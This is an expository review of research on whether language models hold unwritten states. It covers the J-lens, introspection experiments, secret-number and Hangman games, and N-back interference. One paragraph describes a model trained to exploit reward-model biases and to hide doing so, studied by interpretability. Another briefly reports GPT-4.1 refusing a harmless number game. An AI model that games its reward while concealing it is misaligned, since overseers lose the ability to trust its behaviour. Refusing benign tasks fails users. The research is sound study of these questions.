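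How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the computation behind each output into a short code and measured how much the code revealed about later tokens. On text from an artificial grammar, the code mostly revealed the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, it also revealed a comparatively large amount about more distant steps, even in models trained only to predict the next token. But the right first step depends on the rest of the route, so a model may need to plan the route just to predict the next token. The path-finding result is therefore also compatible with breadcrumbs.

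### A list of words the model might say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a method for reading such preparations directly, at least when they have a one-word name. The researchers work at Anthropic and applied the method mainly to the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from the fact that a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ shifts the final hidden states at that token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over tokens and a thousand prompts:

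$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$, and then by $W_U$, the matrix the model uses to score its vocabulary, gives a ranked list of words. These are the words that the state would tend to make the model output, now or later, in an average context. Each word also has a direction in activation space, called its J-lens vector.

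The vectors make it possible to exchange one idea for another. If $V$ contains the vectors for two words, the researchers compute the hidden state's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and swap the two:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the entries of $c$. If the coordinates were 5 for "fight" and 1 for "light", they become 1 and 5, and everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

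Gurnee and colleagues used this swap to test whether Claude plans its rhymes. They gave it the line "The soldier marched into the night," to complete as a couplet. At the start of the second line, the J-lens already showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme influenced the word before it too. But they made the swap at every token position, so the result doesn't show whether the plan was active throughout the line. The plan could have been stored only at the line break, and the model could have read it from there when choosing "coming".

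Another result looks more like pre-caching. A user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the J-lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose, it showed "safe". In the same model before assistant training, it showed words like "pain" and "now" for both doses. A warning doesn't help predict the next word, "gone", but the reply should include one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a trained assistant can use the user's tokens to prepare its reply because it no longer has to predict them. They found similar differences with messages about bereavement and other hazards, in sets of only nine or ten prompts. They did not test whether the reply depended on what the model had computed at those tokens.

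### Thinking about fruit while copying a sentence

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests the closest counterpart to a filled delay by telling models to think about a word while they write an unrelated sentence. Lindsey reports that the models could change their activations in response to the instruction.

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", a token inside "crookedly", the J-lens's top word across a range of layers was "orange". In the final layers it was "edly", the token the model was about to write.

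Words for the idea almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. Mentioning it without any instruction to think about it had nearly as much effect as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the idea didn't reduce how often it appeared compared with a bare mention, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The idea appeared much less often than after a bare mention only when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task, and this was true of every model tested. Much of the apparent concentration may therefore be priming, and the best evidence of control is the model's ability to make an idea less active.

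These rates are also poor measures of persistence, because Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the idea ranked first even once, at any copied token in any layer. In their examples, the idea sometimes disappears between tokens. When the model had to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared at "ook", but neither appeared two tokens later at "on" in the layer shown. A person's attention might also lapse for a moment, but the model can retrieve the idea at any later token because the instruction stays in the cache.

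The pattern was different when Claude had to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying the same sentence. At the token "ook", successive layers showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". This looks more like doing the calculation at that token than remembering an earlier answer, although the model could also have retrieved each intermediate result from the cache at the layer where it appeared.

The calculation also seemed to displace other content. At tokens where one of two remembered ideas was active, the other was active 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected by chance. For an idea and a calculated answer, the figure was 9%, compared with 29% expected by chance. The answer still reached the top five words somewhere in the copied sentence in 72% of the trials that combined an idea with a calculation, down from 95% when the model had only the calculation to do.

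In ordinary text, the top word in the J-lens stayed the same across neighbouring tokens more often than chance would predict. The effect began about a third of the way through the layers, peaked in the middle and faded near the end, where the J-lens mostly shows the next token. As with the slow components of hidden states, this repetition doesn't show whether the model carried the word forward or arrived at it again.

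The model can also retain information that the J-lens does not show. In another test, Claude continued passages with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. It broke the lines in about the right place although no number words appeared in the J-lens, and swapping any numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". The model had the count in all three cases, but did not convert it into a form that the J-lens can read unless the question required it.

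### Noticing a planted idea

A researcher can also add the vector for a known concept directly to a model's activations, as in one of Lindsey's experiments, and then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. According to a summary of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the strongest model both detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the test on models with public weights and also found modest detection rates, but the models never claimed to notice a concept when none had been planted. Frequent false alarms would have made the rare successes weak evidence. The models lacked the ability to detect planted concepts before they were trained as assistants. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that noticing a disturbance and identifying it are separate abilities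 in large open models. The models could often tell that something had happened but could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words. A model that says it notices something may therefore have detected an unusual activation without detecting its content.

A second test by Lindsey examines memory more directly. The researcher inserts a word the model did not choose into its answer, then asks the model whether it meant to say that word. In some trials, the researcher also injects the concept of the word before the answer begins. If the model checks the word against what it had represented earlier, the injection should make it more likely to accept the word as its own. Lindsey concludes that some models use their earlier intentions to tell their own words from inserted ones. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally showed the most introspective awareness across the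 study, but the pattern across models was complicated and depended on their later training.

The result is evidence of retrieval, since the question comes after the answer and the model has to look back. The intention need not have stayed active in between. A simpler interpretation is that the model checks only whether the word fits the context, which now includes the injected concept.

Gurnee and colleagues traced part of the route that such information takes. They wrote the start of the model's reply, including the claim that it had detected a thought, so that the model only had to name the thought. With no injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", the sort of common, concrete word that Lederman and Mahowald describe. But "elephant" also ranked near the top of the J-lens at a comma earlier in the prompt, so the model may not have made the answer up entirely. When the researchers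 injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" into the user's message, the model named lightning at the right point in its reply and not before.

They then looked for attention heads whose weights were especially suited to copying J-lens vectors from one position to another. Switching off the top 1% of heads on this measure, all in the middle layers, cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off equally many random heads in the same layers didn't lower it. The loss was also fairly specific, because the model's most likely next word in ordinary documents changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. (The 54% isn't comparable to Lindsey's 20%, because here the model didn't first have to notice the injection.)

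This is good evidence that a few attention heads fetch the planted idea from earlier positions when the model needs it. The idea had no visible effect on the words in between, though it may still have affected their hidden states.

### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues interpret their findings through global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised brain processes run in parallel, outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that these processes can access. The workspace holds little at a time, and its contents are available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control.

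Their candidate for a workspace in Claude is the "J-space", the part of a hidden state that a combination of a few J-lens vectors (usually up to 25) can reproduce. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in hidden states. To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, they split the model's representations of concepts in two and swapped each part separately.

In one test, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it answered questions with an unstated middle step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Replacing "spider" with "ant" in that middle step changes the answer from 8 to 6.

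| What the researchers swapped | Named item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer in first place |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| Remaining part | 5% | 28% |
| Remaining part, with relevant J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part contained only about 6% to 7% of the concepts' variance in the first test and 10% to 15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. The researchers built the lens from directions chosen for their influence on the model's output, so some of the effect on its reports is expected. The second test is more impressive because the model never writes "spider".

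Different parts of the model can also use the same J-space content. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same method worked in 76 of 192 cases. It worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none for numbers, so either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the J-lens doesn't capture how it represents them.

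When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements barely changed. Performance on mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working. They suggest that the written steps replace what the J-space would otherwise have to hold, which would mean the model was using the text as memory.

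In the brain, information is thought to enter the workspace suddenly, a process called ignition. The researchers looked for something similar by blending the embeddings of two country names. In early layers, the hidden state reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, it was usually close to one country or the other. The J-lens begins to give readable results at the same depth. Because the blending measurement doesn't use the J-lens, it is a useful independent check.

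The evidence for limited capacity is harder to interpret. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-lens's top 25 at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. But when Claude read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared by the time it had read the first few, so the J-lens was evidently showing the category "animal" rather than a memory of each word. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared almost at once.

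The comparison with the brain is weakest in how content is kept active over time. In people, feedback between brain areas can sustain the contents of the workspace for some time. A transformer has a separate J-space at each token, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that it doesn't need to maintain anything because attention gives later tokens access to earlier states. They compare this to activity-silent storage and expect the contents of the J-space to change more abruptly than human thoughts do. They also found no clearly separate specialised processors and don't know what causes an idea to enter the J-space.

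Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from invited experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They discussed the work with Lindsey over several rounds while Anthropic was still revising it, partly in answer to their questions. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), is therefore informed criticism but not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the research doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

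### Emotions, moods and permanent states

Emotion seems a good candidate for a lasting state, since human moods can outlast their causes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, identified representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an example from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a user writes that everything is terrible, and the "loving" vector becomes active before Claude's sympathetic reply and stays active during it.

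An emotion vector that stays active while the model replies to a sad message could reflect a mood, but it could also stay active because the model reassesses the conversation at every token. The sad message and the sympathetic words already written remain in the cache throughout the reply. In another example, emotion vectors follow Claude's reaction as a situation becomes more dangerous, which repeated reassessment would also produce. To count as a mood, the emotion would have to stay active after the conversation moved on to something unrelated, and neither example tests that. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the earlier work also found that the same vectors represent the emotions of the user and of characters in a story, so an active vector may not describe Claude.

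A state can even look permanent when the model carries nothing over between conversations. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models (the systems that grade a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared in the J-lens at the start of its replies, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without this training. Nothing in the arithmetic question suggests either word, and the model had no earlier conversation to draw on, so its weights must have produced them again each time.

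## Choices the model claims to have made but not written down

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt or the researcher supplied whatever the model had to keep in mind, but in a guessing game the model has to supply it. A user asks the model to think of a number without saying it, the model replies that it has one, and the user starts asking questions about it. If the model really chose a number, its answers should all fit that number, whichever questions the user asks.

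Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that chat models don't make the unwritten choices they claim to have made. Their example was twenty questions, in which one player secretly picks an object and the others try to identify it. After a dozen answers, a model can name an object that fits them all. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well.

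Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this argument with three games in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They are a different team from Huang and Liu, who edited the cache between two digits. They define latent state persistence as the ability to create an internal variable, keep it and work on it over several turns without writing it down. They object to psychological tests such as the N-back task because the items stay in the context window, where the model can look them up. In their games, the variable never appears in the text. They conclude that current models lack this ability, but their results don't support so strong a claim.

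### Ten questions about one number

In the simplest game, Huang and colleagues ask the model to think of an integer between 1 and 10. The same acknowledgement follows in every trial, claiming that the model has thought of one. They then ask only whether the number is $i$. They ran 200 trials for each of the ten numbers.

Suppose that the model settles on a number $x$ before the question, that the question has no influence on $x$, and that the model answers truthfully. It then says "yes" exactly when $x = i$, so

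$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(x = i) = 1,$$

because $x$ has to be one of the ten numbers. The model doesn't have to choose evenly. If it picks 7 half the time and 3 half the time, it says "yes" to each of those in half the trials and never to the others, which again adds up to 1.

| Sum of "yes" frequencies | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 |
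| Near 0 | o1-mini (−0.005), QwQ-32B (0.005), o4-mini (0.030), Llama-3.3-70B (0.045) |
| Between 0.2 and 0.7 | o3-mini (0.205), Llama-3.1-70B (0.465), DeepSeek-R1 (0.640) |
| Near 1 | Llama-3.1-8B (0.980), GPT-4o (August 2024, 1.085), Llama-3.1-405B (1.195) |

The figure for o1-mini is impossible, since frequencies can't add up to a negative number. With 200 trials per number, one "yes" adds 0.005, so o1-mini probably answered "yes" once in 2,000 trials and the minus sign is a misprint. The models' "yes" answers were mostly to 7, which is also the number people tend to pick.

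### Why a sum of 1 doesn't reveal a choice

A truthful model with a fixed choice must score 1, but a model can also score 1 without choosing anything. Suppose a model says "yes" to its own number with probability $h$ and to any other number with probability $f$. Its sum is then

$$h + 9f.$$

A truthful model has $h = 1$ and $f = 0$, and scores 1. A model with no number in mind that answers "yes" to any question one time in ten has $h = f = 0.1$ and also scores 1. A model that has chosen a number but always says "no" scores 0.

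A model that says "yes" one time in ten is plausible. Language models learn to predict text, and in transcripts of people playing this game, about one first guess in ten would be right if the guesses were random. A model that reproduced those odds perfectly would pass the test by predicting well. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models are estimating how likely a guess is to be right, and that this produces sums near 0 because models lean too far towards the likelier answer, "no".

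The scores near 1 also look accidental. A truthful model with a fixed choice would score 1 for every range of numbers. The August version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 for numbers from 1 to 10, which is within sampling error of 1, but it scored 2.025 for 1 to 9, 2.18 for 1 to 3, and 0.08 for 1 to 20.

Seven models claimed to have a number between 1 and 10 in mind and then denied all ten possibilities, for a sum of 0. This shows that either the claim or one of the denials was false, but not which.

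### The same text, continued in different ways

The text before the question is the same in all 2,000 trials, so whatever the model stored in its cache by that point was also the same, apart from rounding. If the model had chosen a number, it chose the same one in every trial, and truthful answers would be "yes" all 200 times it was asked about that number and "no" every time it was asked about another.

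The August GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. These can't be the shares of trials in which it had picked each number. The variation must have arisen after the question, mainly when the software sampled the answer. At a very low sampling temperature, which makes the software nearly always take the likelier answer, "yes" to 7 rose to 89.5% and the sum was 0.985. A change in how the software draws tokens can thus make the same model look much more as if it had chosen 7. (Even when the settings allowed only the likeliest token, the model said "yes" to 7 in just 82% of trials, so the provider's computation probably varied a little between calls.)

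The LessWrong essay *There is no one there* describes a version of the test that doesn't need frequencies. A Mistral model, run at temperature zero, wrote that it had chosen a number between 1 and 100. In one continuation it wrote that the number was greater than 50, and in another that it was 50 or less. The essay reports the same result for Claude Opus 4.6. No number fits both answers, but a model that had chosen one might still give them if it tended to agree with whatever the question suggested.

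One commenter on the essay distinguishes between producing a random number and storing one, which the game tests together. Only token sampling is random, and the rules forbid the model to write the number as a token, so the model may fail because it cannot choose randomly, even if it could have stored a choice. The commenter adds that if the number first appeared in a late layer, the model could perhaps state it later but not do much reasoning about it.

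Identical caches don't rule out a stored favourite, since a person who always picks 7 has still picked a number. But a model with a strong favourite should reveal it when asked directly. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this on two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten options, told it to choose one secretly, and inserted a scripted reply that read only "DONE". When asked later which option it had chosen, each model spread its answers across the ten. When the prompt instead specified the secret choice, that option got about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov let the model pick an option in writing and left it in the conversation, the model kept to it in about 99% of continuations.

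These results also cast doubt on an earlier study, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In its games, a model answered yes/no questions about its secret choice from ten listed numbers. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns, even at zero temperature, and every model changed its answer at least once in nearly every game. Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the added question is new text, so the answer may not reflect anything that existed before the question. In a repetition of the test, the drift nearly disappeared when the prompt stated the choice, which suggests that the model had not made a choice when the prompt didn't state one.

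Shkolnikov, an independent researcher working alone, measured the probabilities of answers, not the models' activations. The experiment is good evidence that the models did not strongly favour a number they could report, but they may still have had a weak preference or stored a number that the question failed to retrieve.

### Two hundred and fifty comparisons

In Huang and colleagues' second game, the yes-no game, the model is asked to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with familiar things. The researchers ranked 15 things by volume, 15 by length, 15 by weight, ten by density and five by hardness, and drew the questions at random. A trial ends in failure when no object could fit all the answers, for example because the model has said its object is heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

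GPT-4o contradicted itself after 74.55 questions on average, and answered all 250 without a contradiction in 13.5% of its 200 trials. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in every trial, after 41.43 questions on average.

Huang and colleagues reason that a player with a fixed object needs only one comparison per question, however long the game lasts, while a player without one has to check each answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as they accumulate. They therefore take the model's contradictions as a sign that it has no fixed object, although their own control experiments make this doubtful.

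| What GPT-4o received | Average questions before a contradiction | Trials without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instructions | 74.55 | 13.5% |
| The correct rankings | 55.34 | 3.0% |
| The object's name at every step | 68.33 | 21.0% |
| The rankings and the object's name | 87.81 | 27.5% |

When the prompt named the object at every step, GPT-4o didn't have to remember it but still contradicted itself in 79% of trials, compared with 86.5% without the name, so most of its failures must have another cause. The name helped more when the prompt also included the rankings, raising the share of trials without a contradiction from 3% to 27.5%, so keeping track of the object probably does matter. But even with both the name and the rankings, the model failed in nearly three quarters of trials. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that maintaining the object internally is the main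 bottleneck.

Small error rates also add up over long games. If a model contradicted itself on one question in 200, it would get through 250 questions without a contradiction only about 29% of the time ($0.995^{250}$), even if it remembered its object perfectly.

A trial without contradictions does not show that the model had an object in mind. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the model can stay consistent by checking each new answer against its earlier ones, which are all in the text.

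### A mind-reading trick

The last of the three games borrows from stage magic. The model thinks of four numbers, then rearranges and discards them without writing them down. Starting from 3, 8, 5 and 1, the routine might go like this:

1. Repeat the four numbers: 3 8 5 1 3 8 5 1.
2. Move the first two to the end: 5 1 3 8 5 1 3 8.
3. Move the first three somewhere into the middle: 8 5 5 1 3 1 3 8.
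4. Set the first number, 8, aside: 5 5 1 3 1 3 8.
5. Move the first number somewhere into the middle: 5 1 5 3 1 3 8.
6. Discard the first two: 5 3 1 3 8.
7. Move the first number to the end, seven times: 1 3 8 5 3.
8. Discard the second number and move the first to the end, four times: 8.

The number left over equals the number set aside, whatever the starting numbers. The amounts in steps 2, 5 and 6 vary between trials, and the number of repetitions in step 8 varies with them. At the end, the user asks for both numbers, and the model succeeds if they match.

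Llama-3.1-405B succeeded in 26% of 150 trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 13%. Nine other models without built-in reasoning scored 5.3% or less, and GPT-4.1 has no score because it often refused on the grounds that it had no numbers to work with. Prompting models to reason step by step raised most scores, to as high as 33%. Models trained to reason at length scored higher still: DeepSeek-R1 reached 100%, o3-mini 97%, QwQ-32B 90%, o1-mini 50% and o4-mini 36%.

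Huang and colleagues plausibly conclude that models can follow the routine only when they write the numbers down. But a match is weak evidence that a model followed the routine, because a model that always answered 7 to both questions would score 100%. About two thirds of the successes of o1-mini and o4-mini did involve a 7. If the numbers ran from 1 to 10, two unrelated random guesses would match 10% of the time, so a model that never matches has probably assumed that the two numbers should differ.

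Even DeepSeek-R1's perfect score doesn't show that it chose four numbers at the start. All the instructions are still in the text when the model gets the final question, so a reasoning model can choose the numbers then and work through all the steps at once. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the software kept the models' reasoning from one turn to the next. The earlier replies follow a fixed script, so there may have been no earlier reasoning to keep.

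### Hangman with a private notepad

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens when the software keeps a model's reasoning, which is text the model writes before it replies and the user doesn't see. Citing documentation from 2025, they say that standard chat software deletes this text between turns. When they played Hangman with Gemini 3 in November 2025, the summary of its reasoning showed it choosing the word "GALAXY". A turn later, when the user guessed the letter A, the summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. Apparently, Gemini no longer had access to the choice it had written down.

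In their main experiment, a program plays against the model for four turns, and the researchers then make several copies of the game. In one copy, they ask the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they ask whether the secret is a particular word, chosen from five that fit the letters so far. One of the five is the revealed word. The model passes if it says "yes" to that word and "no" to the others. They ran the same test with a medical exercise, in which the model plays a patient with a secret diagnosis.

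The private notepad is a short text that the user can't see. After every reply, another call to the model rewrites the notepad, and the software adds it to the next prompt. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

| Game and condition | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, reasoning deleted | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
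| Hangman, notepad | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, reasoning deleted | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, notepad | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

The notepad worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning and took up roughly a tenth of the space, usually under 100 tokens. It was less reliable when the models had to decide when to update it, with Hangman scores of 50%, 72%, 12% and 78%. Four existing memory systems, which save and retrieve parts of the conversation, scored no more than 14% on Hangman because the secret had never appeared in the conversation, leaving them nothing useful to retrieve.

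Some failures have little to do with memory. Qwen3 32B often named the diagnosis during the conversation, which counts as a failure even if the model remembered it. GPT-OSS 20B tended to reject every candidate, including the word it had revealed, much like the models that scored 0 in the number game. GPT-OSS 120B more often accepted several words in Hangman.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model that sees only the public conversation can't both keep a word secret and answer consistently about it. Suppose the letters revealed so far fit both "planet" and "magnet", and the user guesses P. The right answer is "yes" if the secret is "planet" and "no" if it is "magnet". But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so the model must give the same answer, or the same probabilities of each answer.

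The argument holds only if the secret can differ between two games with the same public text. A model that always chose "planet" could answer every question correctly from the public text alone, while the user would still have several possible words to choose between. The proof therefore rules out a secret that varies independently of the conversation, but not a fixed one. This matters somewhat in practice because GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" far more often than any other word. In principle, a model could even vary its secret by deriving it from the randomly sampled wording of its first reply.

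A notepad turns the secret into text that the model can read, so the high scores are evidence that it reads well, much like Shkolnikov's results with a stated choice. According to a comment on *There is no one there*, chat users do this more simply by asking the model to write its secret into the conversation in Base64, an encoding that most people can't read at sight.

### Looking for the choice in the activations

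None of these studies looked for the secret in the model's hidden states. A probe has to be trained on examples with different secrets, but identical prompts give identical hidden states. One could vary the list of options from game to game, train a probe on games where the prompt states the secret, and apply it to games where the model has to choose. If the probe found a consistent choice, swapping the corresponding cache entries between games would test whether the answers depended on it.

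Related experiments have found that models can represent content they have not yet written, or never write. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* reports that a model's activations represent a concept more strongly than normal when the prompt tells it to think about that concept. This held for every model in the study, including one with only 270 million parameters, but the models did not choose the concept, because the prompt supplied it. Esakkiraja, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, and in some cases it could do so before the model had written any reasoning. The model makes this decision itself, but the decision depends on what the task needs, whereas nothing in the number game favours 4 over 9. The filler-dot swaps by Brauer and colleagues come closest to showing the storage that a guessing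 game requires, although the question determined what the models stored.

It is unclear whether a model stores a number when asked to think of one. Ordinary training does little to encourage this. When a person in a training text says "I've thought of a number", the text so far doesn't reveal the number, so the best prediction spreads probability over all the possibilities and narrows it as answers arrive. A model that committed to one number, such as 4, would usually predict the rest of the conversation worse.

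Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its later answers about its secret close to its first one. The share of turns on which the answer changed fell from 37% to 14%, but 95% of games still contained at least one change. The model may also only have learned to give the same answer when asked.

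## Memory load, interference and updating

Psychologists often test working memory by raising the load until people start to fail. In the N-back task, a person sees a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. Huang and colleagues avoided this task in their study of unspoken choices because a language model can look up the letters in its context window. Models still get worse at the task as N grows, as people do, so something other than losing access to the letters must be limiting them.

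### The N-back task

With N = 2 and the letters r, t, k, t, f, k, the task goes like this:

| Letter | r | t | k | t | f | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter two back | – | – | r | t | k | t |
| Correct answer | – | – | No match | Match | No match | No match |

The letter N positions back is the target. The final k doesn't match its target, t, but matches the k three positions back. That earlier k is a lure, a matching letter at the wrong distance. Someone who answers "match" because of it has remembered the letter but confused its position.

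If matches are rare, a model can reach high accuracy by always answering "no match". Researchers therefore prefer a measure called sensitivity, or d′:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

The hit rate $H$ is the share of matches that the model labels as matches, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of non-matches that it labels as matches. The function $z$ converts a proportion into the value below which that proportion of a standard normal distribution lies. If the two rates are equal, d′ is 0. A hit rate of 84% with a false-alarm rate of 16% gives a d′ of about 2.

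Attention can reach a letter six lines back as directly as the previous one, so it is not obvious why d′ should fall as N grows. The architecture does not explain the drop either. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to solve working-memory tasks perfectly, but a varied set of much larger pretrained models did not match it. Those models did worse under higher load, and recent items biased their answers, as happens in people. The models that performed best under load also tended to score higher on standard benchmarks.

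### Two explanations for the same errors

According to the precision account, attention can't single out the target. The letters on either side are only one position away, so they get scores almost as high and receive some of the attention. After training small transformers on the task, Gong and Zhang proposed in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) that self-attention causes the limit.

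Xiong and colleagues favour an interference account. They found that models represent several items in an entangled form, so a model has to suppress the irrelevant items to read out the right one. On this view, a model can attend to the target and still answer wrongly, because information about other letters has affected the decision.

Both accounts predict that models will make errors on lures, but they differ on what happens inside the model. If the problem is imprecise attention, attention should be off target when the model makes a mistake, and sharpening it should help. If the problem is interference, attention should usually be on target even during mistakes, and removing the other letters' content should help more than sharpening attention.

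*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested these predictions on 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a one-sentence instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 letters with four lures. The correct answers to earlier letters stayed in the prompt, so one mistake could not cause the next.

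The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, d′ fell from 4.28 at N = 1 to 1.15 at N = 6. Most false alarms came from lures. At N = 2, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one position away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

### Where attention goes when the model is wrong

Gong used patching to find the five attention heads that mattered most for the task in each model, then checked whether they attended to the target. The heads counted as on target if they gave the target's line at least as much attention as the line before or after it. When the model missed a match, these heads were off target in a median of only 16% of cases at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4.

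When the model missed a match and answered "no match", the heads had usually still found the matching letter. In 41% to 57% of misses, the heads found the letter, but their output already favored the wrong answer. In another 27% to 43%, their output favored the right answer, but later layers lost that information.

This is evidence against the precision account, but it has two weaknesses. The criterion is lenient, since heads that divide their attention almost evenly among the three lines can still pass. The medians also obscure an exception, Qwen2.5-14B, in which attention was off target in 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five heads may be less representative of them. Even so, the attention evidence is weakest for the model most like those in use today.

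In 91% to 96% of lure false alarms, a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, got more attention than the target's. Gong's explanation is that the heads search for the current letter, not for a position. Such a head will find the letter wherever it is, and the model then has to check whether the distance is right. The precision account also predicts the false-alarm result, but on non-matches that the models answered correctly, the heads favoured the target's line only about 25% of the time.

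The models do compute that distance. Gong trained linear probes on the hidden state at the current letter to tell matches from lures, and evaluated them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen match a higher score than a randomly chosen lure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the model's own answers | 0.63 | 0.58 |
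| AUC of the best probe | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Lure false alarms that the probe recognised as lures | 95% | 86% |

The probes did worse on the GPT-2 models at N = 3, classifying only 53% to 69% of the false alarms as lures. In most of the models, though, a simple classifier could decode the right answer from the hidden state when the model gave the wrong one.

The models may have been accepting letters that appeared anywhere in the last few lines, rather than only those exactly N lines back. This would roughly account for their answers at N = 2, where they accepted nearly 90% of true matches and 79% of the nearby lures. Gong checked whether another value of N fitted the answers better, and it did in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or more. But this check could easily miss a "seen recently" rule, which is not an N-back rule for any N. The probe also had an advantage, because it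 learned from many labelled matches and lures, while the model had only an instruction and three examples.

### Removing the competing letters

To sharpen the models' attention, Gong then divided the attention scores of the top three heads by a number below 1. This exaggerates the differences between the scores before the models turn them into weights.

To remove competing content, Gong first averaged the hidden states for each of the 20 letters in the task. The differences between these averages span 19 directions, which together encode which letter is which. If the columns of $U$ are those directions and $\mu$ is the overall average, the intervention replaces the hidden state $h$ with

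$$h - \alpha\, U U^{\top}(h - \mu).$$

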